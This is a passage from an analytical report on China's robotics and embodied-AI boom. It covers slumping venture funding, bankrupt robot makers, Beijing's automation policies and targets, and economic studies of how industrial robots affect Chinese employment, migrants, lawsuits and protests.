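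Unitree's shares have recovered much of their loss. On 23 November they rose by 20 percent, the exchange's daily limit, and closed at 708 yuan, according to *Unitree Robotics shares surge 20% as humanoid robot companies rally* (Zhang, 2026). That was 36 percent below the peak but nearly five times the issue price, so if there is a bubble in robot shares, it has not fully burst.

### How far funding has fallen

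A freeze on listings also affects companies that are far from going public. Venture investors in China have almost no way to cash out except through a listing, so when listings stop, they become less willing to fund start-ups.

According to the investment database ITjuzi, funding for embodied AI peaked in August 2026 at 31.3 billion yuan in 91 deals. By October it had fallen 68 percent to 10.1 billion, and the number of deals had fallen by nearly two-thirds. August was an unusual month, so the table compares October with longer periods. The 2025 total covers robot companies in general and comes from 胡 (2026), in *两年近30家机器人公司倒下*.

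| Period | Funding (billion yuan) | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | nearly 70 | about 5.8 |
| First half of 2026 | 93.5 | 15.6 |
| August 2026 | 31.3 | 31.3 |
| October 2026 | 10.1 | 10.1 |

October's funding was about 35 percent below the monthly average for the first half of the year. It was still well above the monthly average for 2025, when funding more than tripled and the NDRC was already worried about a bubble. Investors have become more careful, but robot companies are not yet short of money.

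These numbers are rough. 胡's *具身智能融资降温* (2026) gives only 17.5 billion yuan for August, from the same database. Another count for the first half of 2026, which includes only disclosed amounts, is about 46 billion, half of ITjuzi's total. Companies tend to announce deals some months after agreeing on them, so some of October's deals probably date from before the freeze, and the true fall may be larger.

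The freeze was only one cause of the cooling. An investor at a state-backed firm told 财联社 that he had mostly stopped looking at embodied AI in June because so many projects were alike and the technology was making little real progress. He said some teams had only patched up open-source software and made demonstrations with it.

Private venture firms have pulled back the most. *机器人融资调整，部分VC“收手”了* (胡, 2026) found that Sequoia China took part in at least 20 embodied-AI deals in the first half of 2026 but in none between the start of October and mid-November. Industrial companies and local state investors were still active. One investor said that industrial companies care more about whether they can work with a start-up than about selling their stake. A maker of robot force sensors said that local investors also hope to upgrade the industry in their area.

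City funding weakens the argument that the boom will correct itself. Cities helped create the excess capacity and are among the last to stop funding it. If private investors pull out while cities keep spending, the surviving companies will depend more on local governments and less on customers, and weak firms could stay in business for years.

### Companies that have failed

胡 counts at least 29 Chinese robot companies that have gone bankrupt, dissolved or stopped operating since the start of 2025. They include Dataa Robotics, which had raised more than 5 billion yuan, and Smorobot, which made pool-cleaning robots.

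Wujing Dynamics is the failure that best fits the story of a bubble. It was founded in February 2026 to make four-legged robots for power stations and chemical plants. Four months later it announced framework orders worth nearly 500 million yuan from state-owned companies, and about as much again in prospective local orders. According to 华尔街见闻, Wujing's staff say it stopped paying wages in August, and by late October it had halted work. Framework orders are agreements about future purchases, so they provide no money for wages until customers take delivery and pay.

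Several of the better-known failures had little to do with the current boom. 胡 notes that Dataa, Smorobot and the Shenzhen company 盈合机器人 all date from earlier waves of investment around 2017 and 2021. 盈合机器人 had agreed to automate a light-bulb workshop, but two years after the deadline the project still did not satisfy the customer. A court ordered the company to return 26.9 million yuan and remove its equipment. Its bankruptcy case began in July, so the listing freeze cannot have caused it.

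The 29 companies are also in different legal situations. Smorobot, for example, entered a procedure that may lead to a restructuring and said at the time that it was still operating. Twenty-nine is a small number for an industry with over 700 companies in Hangzhou alone. Investors expect more failures in 2027, when companies that raised money during the boom will have to show sales.

### From expensive money to fewer robots

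A bubble would slow robotization only if a shortage of money passed through several stages to reach factory floors. First, capital would have to become more expensive for robot makers, as it already has for weaker ones. 华尔街见闻 reports that firms which used to turn down anything under a billion yuan now accept 100 million, and Leo Wang says that some start-ups have had to cut their valuations by 30 to 50 percent. Strong companies can still raise large sums. XPeng's robot business raised more than $900 million in August, and Yicai Global's *Chinese Robot Makers Boost Industrial Investment to Support Embodied AI Partners* (2026) describes AgiBot and Unitree investing in other companies in their supply chain.

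When capital becomes expensive, bankruptcies and takeovers will probably reduce the number of robot makers, although cities may delay this by rescuing local firms.

It is less certain that fewer makers would do less research and build fewer robots. Li's first warning was that crowding leaves less room for research, which suggests that fewer makers could do more of it. If 100 companies are building much the same robot, 80 of them might close with little loss of new knowledge, and the remaining 20 could hire the best engineers. But panicking investors may keep the wrong 20, dropping a company with an unusual design that needs five more years and keeping one with a large order from a city.

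Some start-ups may fail because robot software is improving. 胡 reports that general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 can now control robots to some extent, and one investor thinks that companies making only AI models for robots have lost their advantage. Several people in the industry replied that the general models are still slow and often fail at tasks that depend on touch. If the models overcome these problems, many Chinese robot-software companies could close while robots become more useful.

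People disagree most about the last step, whether less research and production would mean fewer robots at work. Carmakers can buy welding arms whether or not humanoid start-ups go public. The squeeze also seems lighter on companies that sell to factories, since a banker told 黄 that they have a somewhat easier time getting listed. A humanoid bust might therefore barely affect how many industrial robots China installs over the next few years.

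A bust could slow robotization more in later years. Humanoids are supposed to take over the varied jobs that fixed arms cannot do, such as the work of the 20 people left on Gree's air-conditioner line. Unitree earned less than 3 percent of its humanoid revenue from factory and inspection work in the first three quarters of 2025, so investors are still paying for most of the progress toward that goal. If they stopped for several years, humanoids that can do these jobs might arrive later. But a glut could also make robots so cheap that factories buy more of them, as happened with Chinese solar panels and electric cars.

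## The case that Beijing will keep automating and only steer how

Some analysts think that neither fear of unemployment nor a burst bubble will hold back automation for long, because China's leaders know about both dangers and are pressing ahead anyway. MERICS takes this view in its study of embodied AI, which concludes that Beijing considers the gains from spreading AI worth the strain on the labour market. The study attributes this attitude to Xi Jinping's "techno-solutionism", a belief that technology can fix economic, social and political problems. A leader who believes this will see a shortage of workers, slow growth or pressure from the United States as a reason to build more robots. Official warnings would then affect which companies make the robots, where they make them and which jobs are automated first, but the number of robots at work would keep rising.

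MERICS bases this partly on what Xi and his officials say. Xi has repeatedly called for digital technology to serve the "real economy", and policy documents recommend AI for factories, health care, elderly care, consumer spending and even personal relationships. These documents assume that AI will solve problems in these areas without causing worse ones, so they are weak evidence of what Xi would do if he had to choose between robots and jobs. Shujing He, the Plenum analyst, addresses that choice more directly. In Gulf Times' *China pins hopes on society-wide AI push to add jobs*, a Reuters report from March 2026, she says that adopting AI appears "for now" to be a higher priority than heading off job losses, and that Beijing has left itself room to respond later.

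### A shrinking workforce

China's population aged 16 to 59, the official working age, fell by 6.6 million in 2025 to 851 million, according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. The number of people over 60 rose by 13 million to 323 million. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported in January 2026 that this number would reach 400 million by 2035.

Officials have long expected this. AFP's *China's Demographics* (2016) reports a labour ministry forecast that the working-age population would shrink from 911 million in 2015 to as few as 700 million in 2050. The population had fallen by 60 million by 2025, and another 25 years at that pace would bring it to about 700 million. The ministry expected the decline to steepen after 2030. Forecasts for the next 15 years are unusually reliable because nearly everyone who will be old enough to work in 2040 is already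 alive. The Lowy Institute's *Working-age population*, a chart based on UN projections, shows 120 million fewer working-age people by 2040.

Gulf Times reports that about 300 million people will retire within a decade, which threatens pension budgets. If fewer workers have to support more pensioners, each worker must produce more or someone will become poorer. Robots can raise output per worker, but a factory that replaces 50 people with machines stops paying their pension contributions, and the state has to find the money elsewhere, for example by taxing profits.

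ChinaFile's *Human Resources Both Drive and Limit China's Push for Automation* (2020) reports that government planners already considered addressing these labour-market problems one of the most important uses for AI and automation. The targets in the current five-year plan also imply a smaller workforce. In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, labour productivity is to grow faster than GDP every year, which is possible only if the number of people at work falls. In 2025 productivity grew by 6.1 percent and GDP by 5 percent, which implies about 1 percent fewer workers.

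### Growth without property

Xi also wants technology to replace property as a source of growth. In the plan, the government lists property, local government debt and small banks among the risks it still has to defuse. Its growth target for 2026, 4.5 to 5 percent, is the lowest since the 1990s, but it plans for spending on research and development to rise by more than 7 percent a year until 2030.

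The statistics bureau's index of "new growth drivers" rose by 12.5 percent in 2025. China Information News (2026), the bureau's newspaper, mentions new innovation centres for humanoids and embodied AI among the efforts behind the increase. The government designed the index to track industries it wants to promote, so the increase is better evidence of official priorities than of a new source of prosperity.

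Sales of robots are far too small to make up for a property slump. At an August 2026 briefing, NDRC spokeswoman Li Chao said the larger companies in the robot industry had revenue of over 300 billion yuan in 2025 (祝, 2026, *国家发改委谈机器人产业*). That is about 0.2 percent of China's GDP of 140 trillion yuan. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was 24.5 percent higher than a year earlier, but even at that rate the industry would take about seven years to reach 1 percent of today's GDP. Robots can contribute much more by making other industries more productive.

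The growth argument is weakest on demand. Officials acknowledge in the plan that China has strong supply and sluggish demand. A factory that makes more goods while paying less in wages adds to supply and reduces demand. Alicia Garcia-Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Reuters that automation is pushing wages down and will raise youth unemployment further. If she is right, robots could make slow growth worse, at least until exports or government spending make up for the lost wages. But a government that sees technology as the remedy may respond to disappointing growth by investing even more in it.

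### Rivalry with the United States

In the plan, the government describes rivalry between major countries as more intense than ever. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that the government also pledges "extraordinary measures" to gain the lead in AI, quantum technology and other advanced fields. Meicen Sun, a researcher quoted there, says Chinese science policymakers still thought of themselves as catching up five years ago. Guo, Zhang and Ji (2026), three Xinhua journalists, open an article on robots with Xi's call to seize the "commanding heights" of international competition through emerging industries.

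MERICS found that robots' military and police uses also help to sustain support for the industry, even though many robot companies try to distance themselves from such work. That may become harder under military-civil fusion, a national strategy that ties civilian technology to the armed forces. China's ageing population is also a strategic concern. Asia Business Daily's *China’s Population Decline and Aging Pose Constraints in Power Competition with US* describes research by AEI, an American think tank, that treats the country's shrinking workforce as a handicap in its rivalry with the US.

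If Beijing believes that a rival will otherwise get ahead, it has a reason to keep automating even at a loss. A government that wanted robots only to make factories more profitable could stop once layoffs cost more than they saved. Concern about rivals also makes Beijing less likely to abandon a crowded industry. Chinese humanoid makers depend on AI chips and software from the American company Nvidia and on precision parts from Japan and Europe, according to MERICS, and Beijing wants domestic suppliers to replace these foreign ones.

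But rivalry with the United States mainly gives China a reason to be able to make advanced robots. It could lead the world in robot technology, sell machines abroad and supply its army while still protecting couriers and taxi drivers at home. Security concerns make it unlikely that Beijing will leave its robot makers short of money, but they are much less useful for predicting how fast shops and factories will replace people.

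### Targets and money

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature passed in March 2026, lists robotics among the "strategic emerging industries", a group that already has large markets. It lists embodied AI separately, among the "industries of the future", with fusion power and quantum technology. For embodied AI, the government plans to set up training sites, improve AI models and components, and commercialize humanoids faster. According to the IFR, thousands of regional and industry plans must now align with these goals. Arcesati, a MERICS analyst, calls robots and humanoids a big bet by China's planners and warns that embracing AI so completely does not guarantee success.

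Eight government bodies added more specific targets for manufacturing in January 2026. *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), translated by the American research centre CSET, lists goals for 2027 that include 1,000 high-level AI agents for industry, 100 high-quality datasets, 500 widely used applications and 1,000 model companies. The eight bodies also want AI agents built into industrial robots and machine tools, and call for pilot bases, training grounds and "benchmark production lines" for humanoids. They ask leading companies and state-owned enterprises to go first.

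None of these targets sets a number of robots or a share of work that machines should do. The list of signatories may be more revealing, because it includes MIIT and the NDRC, which had warned about crowding among humanoid makers a month before, but not the labour ministry. That ministry may still have commented on drafts.

In a more demanding programme from June 2026, MIIT and SASAC, the agency that supervises state-owned enterprises, told provinces and central state-owned companies to test humanoids in real workplaces. They had to submit plans by the end of June and progress reports by the end of November (Tian, 2026, *From dance to factory floor*). By the end of the year, participants are to have humanoids in regular use in a number of representative workplaces and to have found at least 100 valuable uses for them.

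Caixin's *China Targets 10,000 Humanoid Robots in Commercial Use by End-2026* (2026) describes the goal as more than 10,000 humanoids in commercial use by the end of 2026. The Chinese wording in Xinhua's *实景实训行动启动* (2026) is looser. It sets the goal as the capacity to deploy robots on a scale of ten thousand, which officials could claim to have met with far fewer than 10,000 robots in use.

The planning form for the programme, *人形机器人与具身智能实景实训工作计划表*, includes a sample entry for a battery factory. Before a battery pack leaves the line, a worker plugs in test connectors that carry several hundred volts and may spark. Conventional automation is difficult because the factory makes many kinds of pack in small batches. A humanoid is to take over the task, making each connection within 15 seconds with a success rate of at least 99 percent. The sample target is ten robots by November, with the solution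 copied across similar workplaces in the same organization. China Policy's *real-world training drive targets mass robot deployment* argues that the programme is a state-led way of scaling up rather than another demonstration, because participants must replicate solutions that work.

The state is also trying to offset the high price of humanoid robots. MERICS reports that Chinese humanoids cost 300,000 to 500,000 yuan on average. The brokerage Guotai Securities calculated that a humanoid replacing a worker who costs 80,000 yuan a year would have to cost about 160,000 yuan to pay for itself in two years. Under the June programme, companies can rent robots or pay according to results, which lowers the initial cost. Local officials and state-owned companies are supposed to fund trials. Robots could therefore enter some workplaces before they make commercial sense.

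More money comes from a national venture capital fund and three regional funds, which MERICS says are to invest 1 trillion yuan over 20 years in robotics and other new technologies. That averages 50 billion yuan a year across all these industries, while embodied-AI companies alone raised 93.5 billion in the first half of 2026. The funds could not replace private investors at the height of a boom, but they could keep some companies in business for years after it ended. Local governments have their own schemes. *闵行区推进具身智能产业创新发展的若干政策措施* (2026), from the economic commission of Shanghai's Minhang district, offers up to 30 million yuan toward developing key robot parts.

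### What the NDRC announced with its warning

The August briefing shows how Beijing combines caution with support. Li Chao warned against a blind rush into robots, but also said that embodied AI was moving from small trials to large-scale use. Zhu's account lists many measures to speed up this shift.

The NDRC will plan a network of training sites and build a system for collecting "real-machine data", recordings of physical robots at work. Simulations are cheaper but often miss details such as how a cable bends. The NDRC will also support companies trying different kinds of AI model, including some that turn images and instructions directly into movements and others that predict how a robot's surroundings will change.

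Common technical standards are supposed to make it cheaper to use one AI model in many kinds of robots. A draft guide to standards for humanoids, open for public comment at the time, called for at least 100 key standards by 2028. National pilot bases will bring robot makers together with suppliers and customers and help small companies move from prototype to mass production. The NDRC will encourage companies to open real workplaces in manufacturing, health care, consumer businesses, services and public safety to reliability and safety tests of robots.

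People who expect Beijing only to steer robotization see no conflict between these measures and the warning. If every city builds its own training site, much of the money is wasted, whereas a national network could train more robots at lower cost. Shared standards may put some weak robot makers out of business, but they also make it easier for a factory to buy robots without depending on one supplier. The slowdown in stock-market listings also fits this reading. The government promises in its five-year plan to help "quality" technology companies go public, which it can do while turning away companies with no real customers.

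A reader could easily get a different impression from *China requires robotics industry development to suit local conditions* (2026), published by the state-run Global Times. The headline is about the warning, but most of the article describes the support.

Almost any official warning can be made to fit this interpretation. Someone who is sure that Beijing is only steering can describe a freeze on listings as steering, and a freeze on robotaxis too. Testing the interpretation requires looking at how a measure affects the people who buy or use robots. Officials would be slowing robotization, at least in the affected industry, if they refused permits, capped how many workers a company could replace or withdrew subsidies from buyers. Nothing Li announced in August would slow it, and opening workplaces to robots would speed it up. The freeze on robotaxi approvals after the Wuhan protest did slow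 adoption for several months, so Beijing does not always limit itself to steering.

### Dirty, dull and dangerous jobs

Officials avoid presenting robots as competitors for jobs. Li said in August that many companies were developing robots for dirty, tedious, dangerous or difficult work. She said they fill precisely the gaps where people struggle to keep working, and that they help people and machines work together. In the five-year plan, the government similarly proposes embodied AI for industries with labour shortages or high risks. MERICS cites an August 2025 article on the NDRC's website that calls for thinking of AI in terms of "empowerment" instead of "substitution".

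Local officials use the same language. In *关于征集具身智能方向第三批“揭榜挂帅”项目需求的通知*, Chongqing's economy and information commission (2026) invited proposals for robots in "Dangerous, Dirty, Demanding" work. If robots start with jobs that people are glad to leave, or that employers cannot fill, fewer workers will be angry. Officials can then automate quickly without choosing between robots and social stability.

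But these categories are broad enough to cover much of the economy. Li's examples of useful work for robots included sorting goods in warehouses and guarding buildings, which are jobs many people hold. Chongqing's notice also asks for uses in elderly care, property management, education, medicine and farming. Even at the battery factory, a robot would take over a dangerous task from the worker who currently plugs in those connectors, and whether that worker benefits depends on what the factory offers instead. "Complement, not replace" describes a good outcome, but officials have not turned it into a limit on which jobs robots may take.

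### What could change Beijing's mind

The best argument against this view is that Chinese leaders have dropped firm commitments before. Xi personally backed the zero-Covid policy, as he now backs robots, and the government defended it for almost three years. It then dismantled the policy within weeks in late 2022, shortly after street protests in several cities.

Beijing could make a similar change and give robots less priority without breaking its five-year plan. Officials divide the plan's main targets into binding ones, such as those for grain production and air quality, and "anticipatory" ones, which describe what they expect. The targets for research spending, productivity and unemployment are anticipatory, and none of the main targets is about robots. The government also intends to keep adjusting its list of future industries.

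Beijing might have to slow automation if job losses became severe, because it has few other ways to help workers. MERICS argues that Xi does not intend to build a welfare state, and that nearly 300 million migrant workers, many with precarious jobs and little social protection, are especially exposed to automation. Training is the main alternative. In March the labour minister, Wang Xiaoping, promised large programmes of internships and vocational courses, according to Bloomberg's *China turns to AI as jobseeker numbers top Belgium’s population* (2026). If people finish those courses and still find no work, slowing automation could become more attractive.

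A shrinking workforce does not help graduates looking for work now. The working-age population has been falling for over a decade, yet youth unemployment is close to its record high. The government still aims to create more than 12 million urban jobs in 2026. It also plans to keep raising the retirement age, which eases the strain on pensions but keeps older people in jobs for longer. Even the official magazine Beijing Review (2026) called the labour force "abundant" in its report on the latest population figures.

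The number of young jobseekers will not fall soon either. Asia Business Daily reports that births in China dropped from 18.3 million in 2016 to 8.9 million in 2023. Children born in 2016 will finish university around 2038, so large groups of graduates will keep entering the jobs market for another decade, even as the total workforce shrinks. The shrinking workforce gives Beijing a long-term reason to want robots, but the jobs market may not stay calm while they are being introduced.

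Even so, many of the people now approaching retirement do manual work that few graduates want. Beijing could let robots take over those jobs and still restrain office AI to protect young people's job prospects.

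## Do robots cost jobs in Chinese factories?

Factories that buy robots usually end up employing more people, but less-educated workers in cities with many robots are more likely to lose their jobs. The research therefore fully supports neither the NDRC, which describes robots as filling gaps that people leave, nor Scanlon, who expects displaced workers to make trouble for the Party. If robots mostly do work that factories cannot find people for, few workers have a reason to resist them. This is the first point on which those who expect fear of unemployment to slow robotization disagree with those who expect Beijing to press on.

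### How a robot can destroy and create jobs

When a robot takes over a task, the factory needs fewer people for that task. Economists call this the displacement effect. But the robot may also make the product cheaper, so the factory sells more and needs more people for the tasks robots cannot do. This productivity effect can spread to suppliers, and to shops where customers spend what they saved. Robots also create new tasks, such as programming and repairing them.

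Robots replace many more workers than are needed to operate them. Freeman (2020) estimated that one robot replaced about 15 workers in Chinese firms when China imported most of its robots. ChinaFile cites an MIIT forecast that a million robots would need a little over 200,000 operators, or about one for every five robots. On those figures, five robots would replace about 75 workers and create one job. The two estimates come from different periods, but the gap is so wide that firms would have to sell much more to keep employment from falling.

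Some new tasks are simpler than the old ones. *Are Robots Really Replacing Migrant Workers?*, by Qi, Zhang and Xu, gives the example of circuit board inspectors, who once needed considerable technical knowledge. Now that robots help with the testing, an ordinary worker only has to check that a reading falls within a set range. A robot can therefore turn a skilled job into an unskilled one that a migrant with little schooling could get.

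### Measuring exposure to robots

The IFR counts robots by country and industry, but not by city. Researchers studying how robots affect local jobs therefore estimate each city's exposure from its mix of industries. They multiply each industry's share of local jobs by the number of robots per thousand workers in that industry nationwide, and add up the results.

Suppose Chinese electronics factories have 40 robots per thousand workers and textile mills have 2. A city with half its workers in each industry has an exposure of 21 (half of 40 plus half of 2). A city with 10 percent of its workers in electronics and 90 percent in textiles has an exposure of 5.8. Because the method doesn't count the robots in each city, it will overstate the first city's exposure if its electronics firms use few robots.

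Researchers usually use industry shares from before the robot boom, because robots may since have changed who works where. They also have to account for strong demand in some industries, which may lead firms to buy robots and hire people at the same time, making it look as if robots create jobs. A common solution is to predict China's robot use from robot use in the same industries abroad, since a boom in Chinese car sales does not explain why German carmakers bought robots. The method can still mislead if something else, such as falling foreign demand, affected the same industries in the same years.

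### Workers in cities with many robots

Giuntella, Lu and Wang (2024), in *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?*, applied this method to 7,098 people who had wage jobs outside farming in 2010. Peking University interviewed them every two years until 2016 as part of a national survey. Because the researchers looked at how each person's situation changed, lasting differences between people, such as talent, cannot explain the results.

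They report that a rise of one standard deviation in a city's exposure (a measure of how much exposure typically varied between cities and years) lowered a worker's chance of having a job by 5.4 percentage points, from an average of 81 percent. The chance of being unemployed rose by 4.3 points, so most of those who lost jobs were still looking for work. People who kept their jobs earned about 8 percent less per hour but worked 8 percent longer, and their annual earnings did not change significantly.

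The losses fell mainly on people with little schooling. Giuntella and colleagues found that the chance of having a job fell by 7.2 percentage points among people who had not gone beyond middle school, but found no significant effect on those with at least three years of college. Workers aged 45 to 59 lost more than younger ones, and men lost more than women. Young workers responded by taking more technical training. Some older workers retired early, but too few to account for most of the losses. Early retirees made up 0.4 percent of the sample on average, and such a rise in exposure added about 0.2 percentage points.

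Exposed households also took on 10 percent more debt while keeping up their spending, according to *How do Workers and Households Adjust to Robots?* (Giuntella, Lu and Wang, 2022), an earlier version of the study. Borrowing may have eased the effects of robots for a while, but the families still had to repay the money.

Job losses may have been largest in the state-owned sector, where officials had the most control. Giuntella and Wang (2019), in *Is an Army of Robots Marching on Chinese Jobs?*, compared 261 cities between 2000 and 2016. They found that robots reduced employment in that sector but had no significant effect on private firms or on total employment. They suggest that state firms bought more robots because they received more innovation subsidies. If so, the government helped pay for the job losses. They also warn that the city statistics are unreliable, partly because the population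 figures leave out many migrants.

### Firms that buy robots

Studies of individual firms report more encouraging results. *The cause and consequence of robot adoption in China* (Freeman, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used data on the robots that Chinese firms imported from 2001 to 2012, when over 80 percent of the country's robots came from abroad. Firms that used robots became more productive, employed more people, paid higher average wages and gained market share. *Do industrial robots affect the labour market?* (Zhang, Gan and Fan, 2023) found that adopting robots raised a firm's employment by almost 32 percent, mainly because the firm produced more.

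Average wages can rise without anyone getting a raise, for example when a factory stops hiring packers and takes on engineers.

Firm-level findings differ, however. *The Impact of Industrial Robot Adoption on Labor Force Structure* (Zhang and Gui, 2026) found that robots displaced more work than they created at stock-market-listed manufacturers between 2011 and 2019. Job creation was stronger for high-skilled and low-skilled workers, which suggests that middle-skilled workers, such as experienced machine operators, did worst.

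Companies that automate may also grow at the expense of others. *Artificial Intelligence Application and Enterprise Employment* (Peng, 2024) used the annual reports of listed Chinese companies to measure their use of AI in general, not just robots. Companies that used AI added jobs, while non-users in the same industry lost them. The gains appeared only where AI suited the company's work well and where lower prices attracted many more buyers.

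Robots can raise employment in the firm that buys them while reducing it in the town. Suppose three factories in one town each employ 100 people and make 1,000 fans a day. One buys robots, doubles its output per worker and cuts its price. It now sells 2,200 fans a day and employs 110 people. The other two each lose half their customers and cut their staff to 50, so total employment at the three factories falls from 300 to 210.

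| | Workers before | Workers after |
|---|---|---|
| Factory with robots | 100 | 110 |
| Second factory | 100 | 50 |
| Third factory | 100 | 50 |
| Whole town | 300 | 210 |

A study of firms would find that robots raised employment by 10 percent, or by much more if it compared the first factory with its shrinking rivals, but a study of towns would find that employment fell by 30 percent. If the other two factories were in a different province, the first factory's town would gain jobs, and its officials would have good reason to subsidize more robots. Officials in the other province would have to deal with the angry workers.

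Robots may have helped some Chinese cities keep jobs when exports weakened. *Can Robotization Save Jobs from Slowbalization?* (Ma, Yu and Zhang, 2025) covers 2010 to 2016, when the growth of China's manufactured exports fell from 30 percent a year to minus 7 percent. The study used customs records to locate imported robots and found that cities that had started with more robots lost fewer jobs when exports weakened. At the average change in exports, employment differed by about 0.16 percentage points between a city with fairly few robots and one with fairly many.

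Firms in cities with more robots made up for lost exports by selling more inside China. Some of those sales may have been taken from factories in other Chinese cities, so the result does not show that robots saved jobs nationwide.

*Automation Exposure, Occupational Mobility, and Income Inequality in China* (Niño Zarazúa and Wang, 2026) uses the most recent data on individual workers, from the same Peking University survey as Giuntella but for 2014 to 2022. It finds that people in provinces with more exposure to imported robots had higher incomes and higher-status occupations. The difference from Giuntella's results may be due to the later years or the larger areas studied, since a province can prosper while one of its factory towns loses jobs.

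Niño Zarazúa and Wang also scored occupations by how routine their tasks are, and found that people in routine occupations had lower incomes. The losses were largest among older and better-educated workers. Routine occupations include clerical ones, so office software may have caused more of the losses than robots did.

All of these studies compare some places, firms or workers with others. If robots raised or lowered employment everywhere in China at once, such comparisons would miss it, so the estimates cannot be added up into a national number of jobs lost. But the results for less-educated workers are strong enough to reject the claim that robots in China only fill vacancies.

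### Vacancies that graduates do not want

That claim is still partly true. Fan, Hu and Tang, in *Labor Costs and the Adoption of Robots in China*, compared neighbouring cities on opposite sides of provincial borders, where minimum wages differ. Between 2008 and 2012, a 10 percent higher minimum wage raised a firm's chance of adopting robots by 0.11 percentage points. The effect was negligible in the previous four years. This change fits Cai Fang's account of China's automation up to now, in which firms bought robots as workers became scarcer and more expensive.

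Shen Kaikai, a factory owner in Zhejiang who employs about 250 people, told ChinaFile around 2020 that he struggled to hire. When a machine cuts the number of people a job needs from ten to five, he trains the other five for other work, such as a new production line. He said he can do this because he automates slowly and on a small budget. A plant that replaced hundreds of people at once might not have other work for them.

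China's surplus of graduates does little to fill such vacancies, because assembly-line jobs are for people with much less schooling and give graduates little in return for their years of study. A press article excerpted by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre reports that 52 percent of migrant workers had a middle-school education and 14 percent had only been to primary school. The share of young people entering higher education rose from under 10 percent to 48 percent in the two decades to 2018.

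Young people also dislike the monotony of factory life and expect better pay. Even technical jobs can pay less than they expect. ChinaFile quotes an online forum user who took a vocational course in industrial robots and complained that the first job afterwards paid only 4,000 yuan a month. If robots make factory work simpler, as Qi and colleagues argue, they may create more of the jobs that graduates avoid.

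A robot that fills one of these vacancies does not take a job from an unemployed graduate. But whether there is a shortage depends on what employers offer. A factory that cannot find welders at 6,000 yuan a month might find them at 9,000. If the owner buys a robot instead of raising wages, workers lose the chance to earn more, although nobody is dismissed and they may never find out.

### Shrinking without dismissals

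Factories can also cut jobs by not replacing people who leave. In 2016, reports that Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles iPhones, had replaced 60,000 workers with robots caused public alarm. The figure came from one Chinese plant, which had shrunk from 110,000 workers to 50,000 in three years. According to ChinaFile, later reports attributed the decline less to automation than to young people's pay expectations and waning interest in factory work. Foxconn was still short of workers.

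A plant could shrink that much without dismissing anyone if departures exceeded hiring by just over 2 percent of the workforce each month. High turnover makes this easier. If 5 percent quit every month and the manager replaced half of them, the plant would lose about a quarter of its workforce in a year. Workers who resign usually have no claim to severance pay, and they leave one at a time, so they have little reason to protest together.

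Some of the people who lose out are those who would have been hired later. A villager who never hears about an opening cannot complain to the mayor that a robot took it, so this displacement is less visible, though no smaller. Factories can cut jobs this way only as long as enough workers leave by choice. In a weak job market, workers tend to keep the jobs they have, so a manager who wants a smaller workforce has to dismiss people openly.

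### Migrants who drop out of the figures

Job losses among migrant workers are especially easy to overlook because of hukou, China's household registration system. It classifies people as rural or urban and ties schooling, health care, housing and pensions to where they are registered. Migrants who lose their jobs in a city often have little public support there, which gives them a reason to return to the countryside. China's headline unemployment rate covers only urban areas, so they no longer affect it once they leave.

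Giuntella and Wang found that migrants made up a smaller share of the population in provinces with more exposure to robots, but they had data for only two years, 2010 and 2015. In the 2024 study, Giuntella and colleagues found that exposure to robots had no effect on whether the workers they followed moved. Both results could be correct if robots mainly discouraged new migrants from coming.

Qi and colleagues reached a much more optimistic conclusion. Using surveys of migrants from 2013 to 2018, they found that robots raised the share of rural migrants who had jobs. A rise of one standard deviation in exposure to robots increased a city's migrant employment rate by 0.35 standard deviations, or about 0.9 percentage points. They also found weaker evidence that robots reduced migrants' pay, which they interpret as a sign that the new jobs were simpler.

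But the surveys included only migrants who were still living in the city. Suppose a city has 100 migrants, 85 of them with jobs. Robots eliminate five jobs, leaving 20 people out of work, and half of those go home. Then 80 of the remaining 90 migrants have jobs, so the employment rate has risen from 85 to 89 percent even though there are fewer jobs. Qi and colleagues checked whether cities with robots drew migrants away from neighbouring cities and found no sign of it, but that check would not detect people returning to their villages.

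### Lawsuits and strikes

Displaced workers can also go to court. *Do robots sharpen labour lawsuits in developing countries?* (Tang, Xiao and Luo, 2024) uses published court cases from 286 cities between 2007 and 2019. When a city's exposure to robots rose by one standard deviation, the number of labour lawsuits rose by roughly 9 percent. Disputes over pay and social insurance both increased. The effect was smaller in provinces with more lawyers or a larger share of workers in unions, perhaps because firms there were more careful to keep to their contracts.

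Lawsuits are a sign of conflict, but they threaten officials much less than a crowd does. They may even reduce unrest by giving angry people an alternative to protesting. The figures also depend on how fully courts published their cases, which may have varied between cities.

The evidence on strikes is thin. The main estimate comes from Giuntella and Wang, who used about 8,000 strikes and protests that China Labour Bulletin, a Hong Kong labour rights group, recorded between 2011 and 2016, mostly from social media. They found that a one-standard-deviation rise in a province's exposure to robots increased the rate of strikes and protests by 0.3 standard deviations, and the rate of those over layoffs by 0.6. They urge caution because the records are incomplete. The 2024 journal article by Giuntella and colleagues omits the estimate and leaves the political consequences of automation to future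 research.

There are other reasons to doubt that robots caused the protests. Giuntella and Wang counted a protest as layoff-related if its description mentioned layoffs, closure or relocation, so a protest over a factory moving to Vietnam would count. Exports were also weakening in those years, and Ma and colleagues cite research showing that falling exports caused many more strikes in China. The provinces that exported most may also have been among those with the most robots. Protests by Chinese workers may also make firms automate more, a possibility Liu and Zhang (2023) investigate in *Robots and protest*.

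More recent records do not single out robots as a cause. China Labour Bulletin recorded 1,794 incidents in 2023, more than twice as many as in 2022, and linked the increase to shifting supply chains, unpaid wages and layoffs. Protests in the car industry, one of the heaviest users of robots, were at their highest since 2015, but it blamed intense competition and the switch to electric cars. A worker who loses his job because of that switch may well see a robot doing similar work at a rival's new plant, but he would probably direct his complaint at the employer who owes him money.

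It will be harder to find out what happens next. According to International Viewpoint's *China's labour movement under fire*, China Labour Bulletin is shutting down, and state media tend to cover labour conflicts as problems the government has already solved.

### Who is likely to complain

Most of the job losses that people in China can readily link to AI are in offices and studios. Chan and Fu report that Chinese technology companies have cut or restructured tens of thousands of jobs, partly because of AI, and that translators' pay has fallen by more than half. Factory workers displaced by robots are more likely to be older, less educated and from elsewhere. They have less access to the press and fewer ways to make officials listen.

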